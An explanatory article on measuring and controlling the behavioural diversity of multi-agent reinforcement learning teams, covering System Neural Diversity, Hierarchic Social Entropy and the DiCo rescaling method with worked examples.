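# Setting the behavioural diversity of learning agents to aid exploration, escape poor local optima and study emergent strategies

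## What does it mean to set the diversity of a team of learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a type of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, using rewards. The agents may be robots, players in a simulated football match or pieces of software. Their behavioural diversity is how differently they would act if they all received the same observation. Before 2024, researchers could either give every agent the same decision rule, which fixes diversity at zero, or give each agent its own rule and accept whatever diversity training produced. Since then, they have also been able to choose a numerical level of diversity and hold the team at it during training.

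### Two robots and two goals

*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) explains its method with a small simulated task. Two robots and two goals appear at random positions on a flat surface, and each robot is assigned one of the goals. At every time step, a robot receives an observation (the positions of both goals relative to itself) and responds with an action (a push in some direction). Its reward is how much closer it has moved to its own goal since the previous step.

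A robot's policy is the function that maps its observation to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the robot draws an action. In current practice, a neural network computes this function. Learning means adjusting the network's parameters to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less.

Most work on setting diversity uses actor-critic training. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic is a separate network that estimates how much return to expect from a given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the robots will lack later. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use global information during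 training, such as both robots' observations at once, but afterwards each robot acts only on what it observes itself. However, Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO), which many of the diversity experiments use, trains each critic on only one agent's local observations.

### One network or several

The simplest way to train the two robots is to give both the same network. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this practice, called parameter sharing, to work by Tan in 1993 and its use with deep networks to 2017. Both robots' experience trains the shared network, so the team has only one function to learn instead of one for each robot.

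The drawback of sharing a policy is that agents with the same observations have the same action distributions. This is a serious problem in the two-goal task, because a robot's observation doesn't indicate which goal is its own. Bettini and colleagues found that robots with a shared policy settle at the midpoint between the goals.

More training does not fix this. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) consider a game in which two players each choose between two actions, earning 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If both players use a shared policy that picks the first action with probability $\alpha$, they choose differently with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, one player can always take the first action and the other the second, so the pair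 earns 1 every time. Fu and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient training can find such a pair of policies.

Separate policies need more data, though, since each learns mainly from its own agent's experience. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar trade-off outside robotics, in a language-model system where one role searches for information and the other writes the answer. Sharing one set of trained weights between the roles worked slightly better early in training, but giving each role its own set later worked better, by a growing margin. The proposed explanation is that each role at first benefits from what the other learns, but the two interfere with each other as they specialise.

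Many designs fall between the two extremes. Some share only certain layers, and others prune one common network differently for each agent. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) factor the shared weights into common directions and their strengths, then let each agent learn its own mask over the strengths. Such designs allow agents to differ, but how much they do still depends on training.

### Networks, behaviour and bodies

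Agents with different networks often behave alike. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained four agents with separate policies on a version of the goal task and varied the number of distinct goals from four down to one. Agents with the same goal learned the same behaviour. When all four shared one goal, their System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between the action distributions of every pair of agents, fell to nearly zero, even though their parameters were still separate. For this reason, Bettini and colleagues compare the policies' outputs and ignore their weights.

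Conversely, one network can produce different behaviour when its inputs differ. A common method is to add an index, such as "agent 1" or "agent 2", to each agent's observation so that the shared policy can treat the agents differently. Sometimes the agents' situations differ enough that no index is needed. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, placed two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for one, with two recesses in the middle, so that one robot had to give way. A shared policy learned to use the robots' positions and velocities to determine which one gave way, but it needed about 300 training iterations, compared with 20 for separate policies.

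The shared policy was also fragile on real robots, where velocity estimates are noisy. The pair using it kept swapping roles near the recesses, and only 5 of 10 runs finished within 60 seconds. The pair with separate policies did as well as in simulation. Ten runs of one symmetrical task, using policies without memory, are weak evidence for a general rule. How much sharing a policy hurts also depends on what the agents can observe. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) found that the advantage of letting agents differ disappeared as they made the observations richer.

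This is why the definition of behavioural diversity compares how agents act given the same observation. Two corridor robots with a shared policy may move differently at a given moment, but their diversity is zero because either one would do the same thing in the other's place.

Bettini and colleagues call a team physically heterogeneous if its members differ in hardware, and behaviourally heterogeneous if they can respond differently to the same input. A team can have either kind of heterogeneity without the other. Two identical drones can monitor a site with one surveying from far off while the other goes in for a closer look, and robots with different sensors can run the same policy. Bettini and colleagues also separate teams whose members pursue one objective from teams whose members pursue several. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,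 make finer distinctions, in which agents can differ in what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, what earns them reward, and what policy they follow. Setting a team's behavioural diversity changes only the agents' policies.

Physical differences between agents can shape how their behaviour differs. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated football teams of five with a big, slow goalkeeper, average defenders, and small, fast attackers. At a set level of diversity, the players' behaviour came to differ roughly in proportion to their speed, and each kept its role when the match began from an unfamiliar line-up. Players that shared one policy had been inferring their roles from their starting positions, so in the new line-up they all followed the same strategy,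 whatever their build.

### Emergent, encouraged and set diversity

If agents learn separate policies and nothing sets how different those policies should be, any diversity that results is emergent. Its level depends on the task, the algorithm and, to some extent, the random seed, and the researcher has to measure it to know what it is.

A typical method for encouraging diversity gives agents a bonus when an observer could tell from a trajectory which agent produced it. Other methods add a term to the training loss. In both cases, the researcher chooses the strength of the incentive but does not directly control how different the agents become. The agents also optimise a mixture of the task and the incentive, and the best policy for that mixture may not be the best policy for the task.

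Setting a team's diversity means fixing how much the agents end up differing in behaviour. The 2024 method, Diversity Control (DiCo), does this by rescaling each agent's deviation from a shared policy, without changing the task reward. The target can be higher or lower than the diversity that would have emerged without control. It can also be a range with a minimum or maximum, in which case DiCo intervenes only when the team's diversity is outside that range. The target applies to the average difference between agents over the observations they encounter, and the agents learn where to differ. The two robots, for example, differ most in the area between the goals, where they have to go opposite ways, and little where both goals lie in the same direction.

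The right level of diversity depends on the task. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of delivery drones. The drones can behave much alike if every package is going to the same neighbourhood, but they may need to specialise in different routes if the packages are going to different parts of a city.

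In the large neighbouring literature on population-based methods, diversity means differences between alternative solutions to a problem. These methods train many solutions and try to keep them different, so as to search more widely or to have a stock of strategies to choose from. The members of such a population don't have to act together. A population could consist of a hundred very different teams that each have a behavioural diversity of zero because their agents are identical. Bettini and colleagues limit DiCo to agents that act in the same task at the same time.

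### What a set level might be good for

Exploration means trying actions and visiting situations whose value the agents do not yet know. Team members that all behave alike gather much the same experience, so forcing them to behave differently may widen the search.

A local optimum is a joint policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists. Bettini and colleagues saw an example familiar from football in their simulated teams with a shared policy, where every player chased the ball. A player who drifts a little way off weakens the chase slightly and gains nothing in return until a team-mate has learned to pass, so improvement by small steps tends to leave the whole team chasing the ball.

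The DiCo paper proposes three uses for a diversity level that a person chooses in advance: "boosting exploration, avoiding local minima in the policy search", and inspecting the strategies that emerge at different levels. (Training usually minimises a loss, so a local minimum corresponds to a local optimum of the reward.) The first two uses rest on the same argument, that fixing the diversity shrinks the set of policies training has to search, which should make the good ones easier to find.

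That argument only works if the smaller set still contains a good policy. If the two robots are held at zero diversity, they will never reach separate goals, however long they train. Bettini and colleagues therefore name the choice of level, which takes some knowledge of the task, as the method's main limitation. The choice matters less when the aim is to study strategies, because a researcher who trains the same team at five levels learns something from each, including those where the team does badly.

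### From 2023 to 2026

This work began in January 2023 with the corridor experiments. Bettini and colleagues could not control diversity then, and thought that training already regulated it fairly well, since agents became different where the task required it and stayed alike where it did not, though they needed somewhat more data. They left measuring and tuning diversity to future work. SND followed in May of that year. The journal version, *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2025), also reports keeping a team's diversity at a set point or within a range, and using this to speed up early exploration.

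DiCo appeared in May 2024 and the football study in December. In the football study, teams left to find their own level of diversity often became too diverse to play their best, which weakened the earlier optimism that training could regulate diversity. In June 2025 Amir and colleagues examined which rewards make diversity worth having. Bettini and Prorok co-wrote all three papers in the same University of Cambridge department, so the early evidence comes from one group testing its own tools.

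Other groups have since adopted the method. *Structured Diversity Control* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) weighs differences within subgroups of a team separately from differences between them. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) reduces the computation needed to compare every pair of agents, which grows with the square of the team's size. By comparing a random tenth of the pairs, Ray kept the diversity of 50-agent teams within 1% of its target and cut the computation for each measurement by a factor of more than nine. In October 2026, Patel and Jerath used an automatic controller to set the target. It nudges the target up and down during training and moves it in whichever direction raises the team's return.

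## How is behavioural diversity measured?

Most work on setting behavioural diversity uses System Neural Diversity (SND) to measure it. Bettini and colleagues build SND from the distance between two agents' responses to a single observation.

### From two agents to a team

Suppose two agents, $i$ and $j$, receive the same observation $o$. Each agent's policy returns a distribution over actions, which is normal in most of the experiments. The policy network outputs the distribution's mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each dimension of the action, which determines how widely the agent's actions scatter around the mean.

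The distance between the two distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, $W_2$. If each distribution is a heap of sand, $W_2$ reflects how far the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other in the most economical way. (To be exact, it is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance.) For normal distributions with covariance matrices $\Sigma_i$ and $\Sigma_j$, there is an exact formula:

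$$W_2(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o))=\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\mathrm{trace}\left(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j-2\left(\Sigma_j^{1/2}\Sigma_i\Sigma_j^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)}$$

The policies in these experiments treat the dimensions of an action as independent, which reduces the formula to

$$W_2(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o))=\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|^2}$$

If the policies are deterministic, or the agents' standard deviations are equal, $W_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two mean actions. If the means are equal, $W_2$ depends only on the difference between the standard deviations. For example, $W_2$ is 0.5 between a robot that stays still and one that jitters around the same spot with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one dimension.

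Two agents may respond alike to one observation and differently to another, so the next step is to average over a set of $m$ observations, $o_1,\dots,o_m$. It isn't feasible to include every possible observation, and a policy's response to something unlike its training data may be meaningless. Bettini and colleagues therefore take the observations from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the agents in the environment. They pool what all the agents observed and feed each observation to both policies, so the comparison covers what agent 1 would have done in agent 3's situation. The result is the behavioural distance between the two agents:

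$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o_k),\,\pi_j(o_k)\bigr)$$

A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and SND is the mean of their distances. Written out in full, it is

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o_k),\,\pi_j(o_k)\bigr)\right]$$

where the outer sum counts each pair of agents once.

For example, suppose three agents have deterministic policies and there is only one observation, to which they respond with the two-dimensional actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first and third agents are 2 apart, and the other two pairs are each $\sqrt{2}\approx1.414$ apart, so SND is (1.414 + 1.414 + 2)/3 = 1.609. If a fourth agent joins and copies the first, there are six pairs, with distances of 1.414 (three times), 2 (twice) and 0. SND falls to 1.374, although the team still has all its original behaviours.

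SND is zero when all the agents respond identically to every observation in the set. It has the same units as the actions, so a value of 1 is large for robots whose forces range from −1 to 1 but tiny for robots whose forces range from −100 to 100. Values from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. SND also requires the agents to have the same kinds of observation and action. Comparing a drone with a robot arm would first require working out which of their actions correspond, a problem that Ray leaves aside.

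In the 2023 goal experiment, Bettini and colleagues trained four agents with between one and four distinct goals. The table gives the distances after training, averaged over five seeds, and the resulting SND.

| Distinct goals | Distance between agents with the same goal | Distance between agents with different goals | SND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 1.38 to 1.49 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.33 to 1.44 | 1.18 |
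| 2 (three agents share one) | 0.11 to 0.12 | 1.46 to 1.48 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.07 to 0.08 | – | 0.08 |

All four versions reached the same reward, so the reward curves alone would not have shown that the teams behaved differently. In another experiment, two simulated robots had to travel north side by side, and one had a shape that could shield the other from wind. There was no wind during the first 100 training iterations, and SND stayed at or below 0.5. Bettini and colleagues then switched on a headwind, and over the next 300 iterations the shielding robot learned to go in front, which raised both the reward and SND. When they switched the wind off, the reward returned to its level before the wind, but it was clear from SND that the robots had kept their new formation. When the wind returned 200 iterations later, the robots earned the full reward immediately.

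### Why the Wasserstein distance?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best-known way to compare two probability distributions. Bettini and colleagues rejected it mainly because it can grow without limit as policies become nearly deterministic, which often happens once agents have finished exploring. For two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence is $1/(2s^2)$, so it rises from 0.5 when $s=1$ to 50 when $s=0.1$ and 5,000 when $s=0.01$. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is 1 for every value of $s$.

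With KL divergence, a team's measured diversity could rise a hundredfold just because its agents became more certain of what they were already doing. A researcher trying to hold diversity at a fixed value would therefore be controlling a measure that depends more on the agents' confidence than on how far apart their actions are.

KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going via B. If three agents have means of 0, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 between neighbours but 2 between the outer pair, twice the sum of the two steps. Making the divergence symmetric does not help, because it is already symmetric in this example. Wasserstein distances satisfy the inequality, so two agents that are each close to a third cannot be far from each other.

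The Wasserstein distance is also practical because its formula for normal distributions needs only the means and standard deviations that the networks already output. Several earlier measures estimated the distributions from sampled actions, which adds error. The formula does not apply when agents choose from a list of actions, such as "pass" or "shoot". In a check on such a task, Ray replaced $W_2$ with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. The averaging over pairs stayed the same.

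### Team size and duplicated behaviour

Bettini and colleagues prove that if every pair of agents is the same distance $x$ apart, SND equals $x$ however many agents there are, because the mean of any number of copies of $x$ is $x$. A researcher can therefore choose a target diversity without adjusting it for team size.

Many agents can all be equally far apart, even though no more than three points on a flat surface can be. This is possible because the distance between two agents is an average over many observations, so agents that are unequally spaced in each situation can be equally spaced overall. In the navigation task, where actions have only two dimensions, SND stayed between 1.42 and 1.51 as the team grew from two agents to eight, each with its own goal.

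The other property concerns duplication. Suppose that $n$ agents split equally into $n_c$ groups, with identical behaviour inside each group and a distance $x$ between any two groups. Pairs within a group contribute nothing. Each pair of groups contributes $(n/n_c)^2$ pairs of agents at distance $x$, and there are $n_c(n_c-1)/2$ pairs of groups. Dividing the total distance by the number of pairs in the whole team gives

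$$\mathrm{SND}=x\,\frac{n(n_c-1)}{n_c(n-1)}$$

SND therefore rises with the number of groups and falls as more agents join the existing groups. With two groups, it is $x$ for two agents and $0.67x$ for four, and it approaches $0.5x$ for very large teams. In the navigation task with two goals, the measured values were 1.49 for two agents, 0.98 for four and 0.81 for eight, close to the formula's predictions.

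Whether a measure should behave like this depends on its purpose. A team with three spare goalkeepers has less variety per player than a team with one, but it may cope better when a goalkeeper breaks down. SND measures the loss of variety but not the value of the spares.

### Hierarchic Social Entropy

An older measure treats both cases differently. In robotics research before 2000, a team counted as either homogeneous or heterogeneous, with nothing in between. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, replaced that label with a scale based on Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a fraction $p_k$ of the agents belongs to group $k$, the entropy is

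$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A team's entropy is 0 if its four robots are identical, 0.811 if one differs from the other three and 2 if all four are different. Balch applied this simple version of the measure to simulated football teams of four. When each robot was rewarded only for its own goals, all ten teams had an entropy of 0 because every robot had learned the same attacking policy. They lost with an average score of about four to six. When all the robots shared the reward for every goal, the teams developed forwards, goalkeepers and players in between. Their entropy was 1.5, and they won by about six to four. However, the reward scheme changed along with the diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the wins.

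Simple entropy requires deciding which agents count as alike, and it ignores how different the groups are. Balch solved both problems by calculating entropy at every possible threshold $h$, where agents no more than $h$ apart belong to the same group. As $h$ increases, groups merge until the whole team is in one group and the entropy is zero. Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE) is the area under the curve of entropy against $h$.

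The three agents in the earlier example are all in separate groups while $h$ is below 1.414, and the entropy is 1.585. Between 1.414 and 2, the middle agent is close enough to group with either of the others. Balch's method allows groups to overlap, so there are two groups of equal size, with an entropy of 1. Above 2 there is one group, with an entropy of 0. HSE is therefore 1.414 × 1.585 + 0.586 × 1 = 2.83. If each of the three agents gains an identical partner, the proportions and HSE stay the same, while SND falls from 1.609 to 1.288. If only the first agent gains a partner, the proportions change and HSE also falls, to 2.69.

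Bettini and colleagues compared the two measures in the navigation task, first giving every agent its own goal and then dividing the team equally between two goals.

| Agents | SND, own goals | HSE, own goals | SND, two goals | HSE, two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 4.32 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 5.21 | 0.81 | 1.91 |

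HSE, unlike SND, reflects the fact that a team with eight goals has more kinds of behaviour than a team with two. It doesn't reflect that a team of eight agents with only two goals is full of duplicates, but SND does. HSE should have stayed constant in the last column, but it crept up because agents with the same goal never became identical, and at very low thresholds even tiny differences put them in separate groups.

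The two measures can also rank teams in opposite orders. Bettini and colleagues designed a task in which a rowboat has two agents on each side, each applying a force between −1 and 1. The boat turns fastest when the two sides push in opposite directions at full strength, which gives an SND of 1.33 and an HSE of 2. If the four agents instead apply evenly spaced forces of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, no two of them act alike, but SND falls to 1.11 while HSE rises to 3.06. A high SND can therefore come from just two opposed groups, and raising the SND target doesn't guarantee more roles.

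### What the average hides

Any single number for a team discards information. Bettini and colleagues compare a team of three agents whose pairwise distances are 4, 4 and 1 with another whose distances are all 3. Both teams have an SND of 3, but the first has two similar agents and an outsider, while the second has three equally distinct agents. Balch conceded the same about entropy and compared it to a thermometer, which helps people choose clothes but doesn't describe individual molecules.

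Researchers can solve this problem by keeping the table of pairwise distances, which they have to compute for SND anyway. The sum of an agent's row shows how much it contributes to the team's diversity. If one agent of four differs from three identical team-mates, for example, it accounts for half the total and each of the others for a sixth. The table grows quickly, however. A team of 500 has 124,750 pairs, and Ray found that computing SND for a team that size took about 15.5 seconds each time. SND also gives every pair the same weight, whether or not the two agents ever interact, which is one reason Ray proposes averaging over selected pairs instead.

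Averaging over time can also hide differences. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) describe two agents that always behave differently from each other but swap roles halfway through a run. Their policies are identical when averaged over the whole run, so SND is zero. Measuring SND at each moment avoids this. The paper's own measure, Neural Manifold Diversity, compares behaviours regardless of which agent performs them.

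SND also depends on which observations are in the set. Suppose two robots' actions are 2 apart in one kind of situation and identical everywhere else. If that situation makes up half of the observations, the distance between the robots is 1, but if it makes up a tenth, the distance is 0.2, even though the policies are the same. Using more rollouts reduces the random error but does not remove this dependence, because the agents' behaviour determines what they observe. SND can change during training just because the team has started to spend its time in different situations.

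Situations are deliberately weighted by how often they occur, as they were in Balch's measure. In an invented log of two robots that carry objects to different bins, the robots' policies differ in only 6 of 16 situations, but the robots spend 60% of their time in those six. The weighted difference is 0.6, compared with 0.375 if every situation counts equally. (The paper's total is 0.55, because its table has a zero where one entry should be 0.05.) The drawback is that the most important situation may be rare and so get little weight. Bettini and colleagues trained two robots of different sizes, joined by a rod, to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small one. Teams whose robots didn't behave differently while lining up with the gaps never got through, but SND still fell as training went on, because the robots could behave alike for the rest of the journey.

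### Actions and outcomes

SND compares agents' actions, but different actions don't always lead to different results. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of a simulated football player who stands far from the play and takes arbitrary actions that don't affect the match. A measure based on actions can give this team a high diversity score, even though anyone watching would see no difference in strategy.

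Their other example is a grid in which an agent walks from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two possible policies follow the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. To a human, the diagonal routes look similar and the edge route looks different. A Wasserstein distance between the policies' actions gives the opposite result, with 1/2 between the two diagonal routes and 1/8 between one of them and the edge route. Fu and colleagues also measured the distance between the squares visited, and got 5.7 for the first pair and 11.3 for the second, which matches the human judgement. These comparisons are between alternative solutions to a task, not between team-mates, but the objection also applies to SND because it too compares action distributions.

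The distance between two policies' outputs can overstate the difference between their actions. Many policies keep actions within bounds by passing outputs through a squashing function such as tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. If two agents have outputs of 2 and 4, their actions are 0.96 and 1.00. Büchi and colleagues note that the simple formula for normal distributions no longer holds after squashing, and that the distance before squashing is only an upper bound on the distance after it. SND can also understate differences in behaviour. Two robots that steer slightly differently at a fork in the road may end up far apart, but SND would record only the small difference in steering.

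One alternative is to choose an outcome and compare agents on that. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents by their distance from a landmark one step later, in a task where agents of different colours spread out to matching landmarks. When every agent was measured against the same landmark, the policy distance between agents of different colours was about three times that between agents of the same colour. When each agent was measured against its own matching landmark, all the policy distances were below 0.01. The agents went to different places but all followed the rule "go to your own landmark", so whether the team counts as diverse depends on whether the researcher describes behaviour by destination or by rule.

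*Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) also notes that agents can behave differently without having distinct roles, and uses several measures together instead of a single score. This is sensible for describing a trained team, but holding a team at a set level of diversity during training requires a number that the algorithm can recompute at every update. Outcomes depend on the environment as well as the policies, and Fu and colleagues say that the distribution of states a policy visits is usually intractable to calculate. SND, by contrast, requires only a batch of observations and the policies' outputs.

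## How can a team be held at a chosen level of diversity?

DiCo holds a team at its target SND by building the target into the agents' policies.

### A shared policy plus deviations

A DiCo team has one network that all the agents share and one further network for each agent. Given an observation $o$, the shared network outputs $\pi_h(o)$, and agent $i$'s own network outputs a deviation, $\pi_{h,i}(o)$. The agent's policy is the sum of the two:

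$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

The sum sets parameters of the agent's action distribution, such as its mean, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. Every agent's experience trains the shared network, so the agents can learn common skills together, while the deviations let them behave differently. In the experiments of Bettini and colleagues, unconstrained teams use this sum unchanged.

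Controlling diversity takes one more step. At each policy update, the algorithm uses the observations in the current batch of training data to compute the SND of the deviations alone, written $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$. It then multiplies every deviation by the target divided by this value:

$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

For example, suppose the three actions from the previous section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), are the deviations of three agents. Their SND is 1.609. For a target of 0.8, the factor is 0.8/1.609 = 0.497, and the deviations shrink to (0.497, 0), (0, 0.497) and (−0.497, 0). The distances between pairs are now 0.703, 0.703 and 0.994, which average 0.8. If the shared network outputs (0.3, 0.2), the agents' actions are (0.797, 0.2), (0.3, 0.697) and (−0.197, 0.2), and the distances between them are the same. A target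 of 1.8 would give a factor of 1.118 and enlarge the deviations. A target of zero would remove them, leaving every agent with the shared policy.

The proof that this always works is short for deterministic policies. Let $c$ be the factor, and let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_{h,i}$ be the outputs of the shared network and of agent $i$'s own network. For any two agents and any observation, the shared part cancels:

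$$\|\pi_i(o)-\pi_j(o)\|=\|\mu_h(o)+c\,\mu_{h,i}(o)-\mu_h(o)-c\,\mu_{h,j}(o)\|=c\,\|\mu_{h,i}(o)-\mu_{h,j}(o)\|$$

Because $c$ is the same for every pair and every observation, the average distance is also $c$ times what it was for the deviations:

$$\mathrm{SND}(\{\pi_i\})=c\,\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}=\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}=\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}$$

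Bettini and colleagues extend the proof to policies that output normal distributions. If the shared network sets one standard deviation for all the agents, it adds nothing to the distances between their policies, and the same steps apply. If each agent's own network sets its standard deviation, the factor multiplies both the standard deviation and the mean deviation. The result still holds, but a larger factor makes each agent's actions more random as well as more different from its team-mates'.

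DiCo also works with other measures of diversity, as long as they meet one condition. A measure $M$ must satisfy

$$M(\{\pi_h+c\,\pi_{h,i}\})=c\,M(\{\pi_{h,i}\})\quad\text{for every } c\geq 0$$

The shared part must therefore not affect the measure, and multiplying all the deviations by a number must multiply the measure by the same number. Hierarchic Social Entropy qualifies because doubling every distance stretches the curve of entropy against the threshold to twice its width, which doubles the area under it. KL divergence does not qualify because, for normal distributions with the same fixed standard deviation, it is proportional to the square of the distance between the means, so halving the deviations would cut it to a quarter.

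Bettini and colleagues also list the determinant of the table of pairwise distances as a suitable measure, but this seems mistaken. Multiplying all the distances between $n$ agents by $c$ multiplies the determinant by $c^n$, so the measure would have to be the determinant's $n$th root, which is multiplied by only $c$.

### What training still decides

The target fixes only the average distance between agents, so agents that differ more in one situation must differ less elsewhere, and the task reward determines where they should differ. Suppose two robots meet two situations equally often, their deviations are 1 apart in each, and the target is 1, so the factor is also 1. If training doubles the distance between the deviations in the first situation only, $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ rises to 1.5 and the factor falls to 0.667. The robots end up 1.33 apart in the first situation and 0.67 apart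 in the second.

Making all the deviations ten times larger would not change behaviour, because the rescaling factor would fall to a tenth of its value. For a related design, Büchi and colleagues prove that the rescaling removes any part of a learning update that would change the team's total diversity.

### The lag in the estimate

The proof assumes that the algorithm divides by the exact SND of the current deviations. Each batch is only a sample of what the agents observe, however, so the measured value jumps about from batch to batch. If the factor followed every jump, so would the behaviour of the whole team. DiCo therefore divides by a running estimate, which it updates with

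$$\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}\leftarrow\tau\,\mathrm{SND}(\{\pi_{h,i}\})+(1-\tau)\,\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$$

The weight $\tau$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest batch counts. The estimate starts out equal to the target.

Smoothing makes the estimate lag behind changes in the deviations. Suppose the previous estimate was 1.0, the weight is 0.1, and the deviations of the three agents now have an SND of 1.609. The new estimate is 0.1 × 1.609 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.061. For a target of 0.8, the factor is 0.8/1.061 = 0.754, so the team's actual SND is 0.754 × 1.609 = 1.213, about 50% above the target. If the deviations then stayed the same, the team's SND would be 0.92 after ten updates in total and 0.84 after twenty.

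Bettini and colleagues compared weights from 0.1 down to 0.001 on the two-goal task, with a target SND of 1 and four seeds per weight. Smaller weights made the measured SND steadier, but it overshot the target and took longer to settle. Larger weights kept the average closer to the target but made it less stable early in training. The arithmetic above predicts this overshoot when deviations grow faster than the estimate.

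Büchi and colleagues smooth their own measure in a similar way, and they describe the lag as largest early in training and negligible over runs of millions of steps. Agents also do most of their exploring early in training, so a study of exploration should report the measured SND alongside the target.

After training, the factor stays at its last value, so the team's SND can move away from the target if the team meets a different mix of situations.

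### Minimum and maximum levels

Sometimes a researcher knows only the minimum or maximum diversity a team should have. DiCo can handle this by making the target depend on the measured SND. To enforce a minimum, it sets the target to the larger of the measured SND and the chosen level, and for a maximum it uses the smaller. It can keep diversity within a range by applying both limits. The table shows the resulting factors when the chosen level is 0.8.

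| Type of control | Factor if the deviations have an SND of 0.5 | Factor if they have an SND of 1.609 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 1.6 | 0.497 |
| Minimum | 1.6 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.497 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Bettini and colleagues suggest using a minimum SND to encourage exploration and a maximum to stop agents straying too far from a strategy known to be safe. But a maximum SND only limits how far agents differ from one another, so the whole team could still move away from the safe strategy together. To prevent that, a researcher would also have to restrict what the agents do in common.

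The target can also change during training, as it does under the automatic controller of Patel and Jerath.

### Diversity outside the permitted range

Simulators usually limit the force a robot can apply. If a policy outputs a force outside the permitted range, the simulator clips it to the nearest permitted value. DiCo measures diversity before this clipping, so the measured diversity can include differences between agents that clipping then removes.

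Suppose two robots can apply forces between −1 and 1 and have a target SND of 1. In one situation out of eight, the first robot outputs a force of 1 and the second a force of 9. In the other seven, their outputs are identical. The average distance between their outputs is 8/8 = 1, so the team meets its target. But clipping turns the 9 into a 1, so the robots always act alike. Training could lead to this solution in any task where acting alike earns more reward.

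To close the loophole, Bettini and colleagues add a penalty for deterministic policies with bounded actions. It equals the largest overshoot by any agent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}}(o)=\max_i\bigl\|\mu_i(o)-\mathrm{clip}(\mu_i(o),a_{\min},a_{\max})\bigr\|$$

Here $\mu_i(o)$ is the agent's output after rescaling, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits of the permitted range. In the example, the penalty is 8 in the unusual situation and zero everywhere else. The penalty doesn't reward diversity, and it is zero for a team whose outputs stay in range. But it is still an extra training objective, so the claim that DiCo leaves the objective unchanged is not strictly true for these policies.

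Squashing functions such as tanh cause a milder form of the same problem. Büchi and colleagues use DiCo's rescaling in their own method and claim exact control only for the outputs before squashing.

### Controlling diversity over every possible observation

Standard DiCo controls the average over observations that the team encounters during training. Bettini and colleagues also describe a version that controls the average over the entire observation space. It uses an additional network, $f$, whose output $f(o)$ is the amount of diversity the team should have at observation $o$. This is a fixed-integral neural network, which makes it possible to calculate the total of $f$ over the whole space exactly and hold it at a chosen value. Bettini and colleagues choose the value that makes the average of $f$ equal to the target. The policies are then

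$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{f(o)}{\mathrm{SND}_o(o)}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

where $\mathrm{SND}_o(o)$ is the average distance between the agents' deviations at that one observation. Dividing by it makes the agents differ by exactly $f(o)$ on average there. With a target of 0.8, for example, $f$ could be 1.5 over half of the observation space and 0.1 over the other half.

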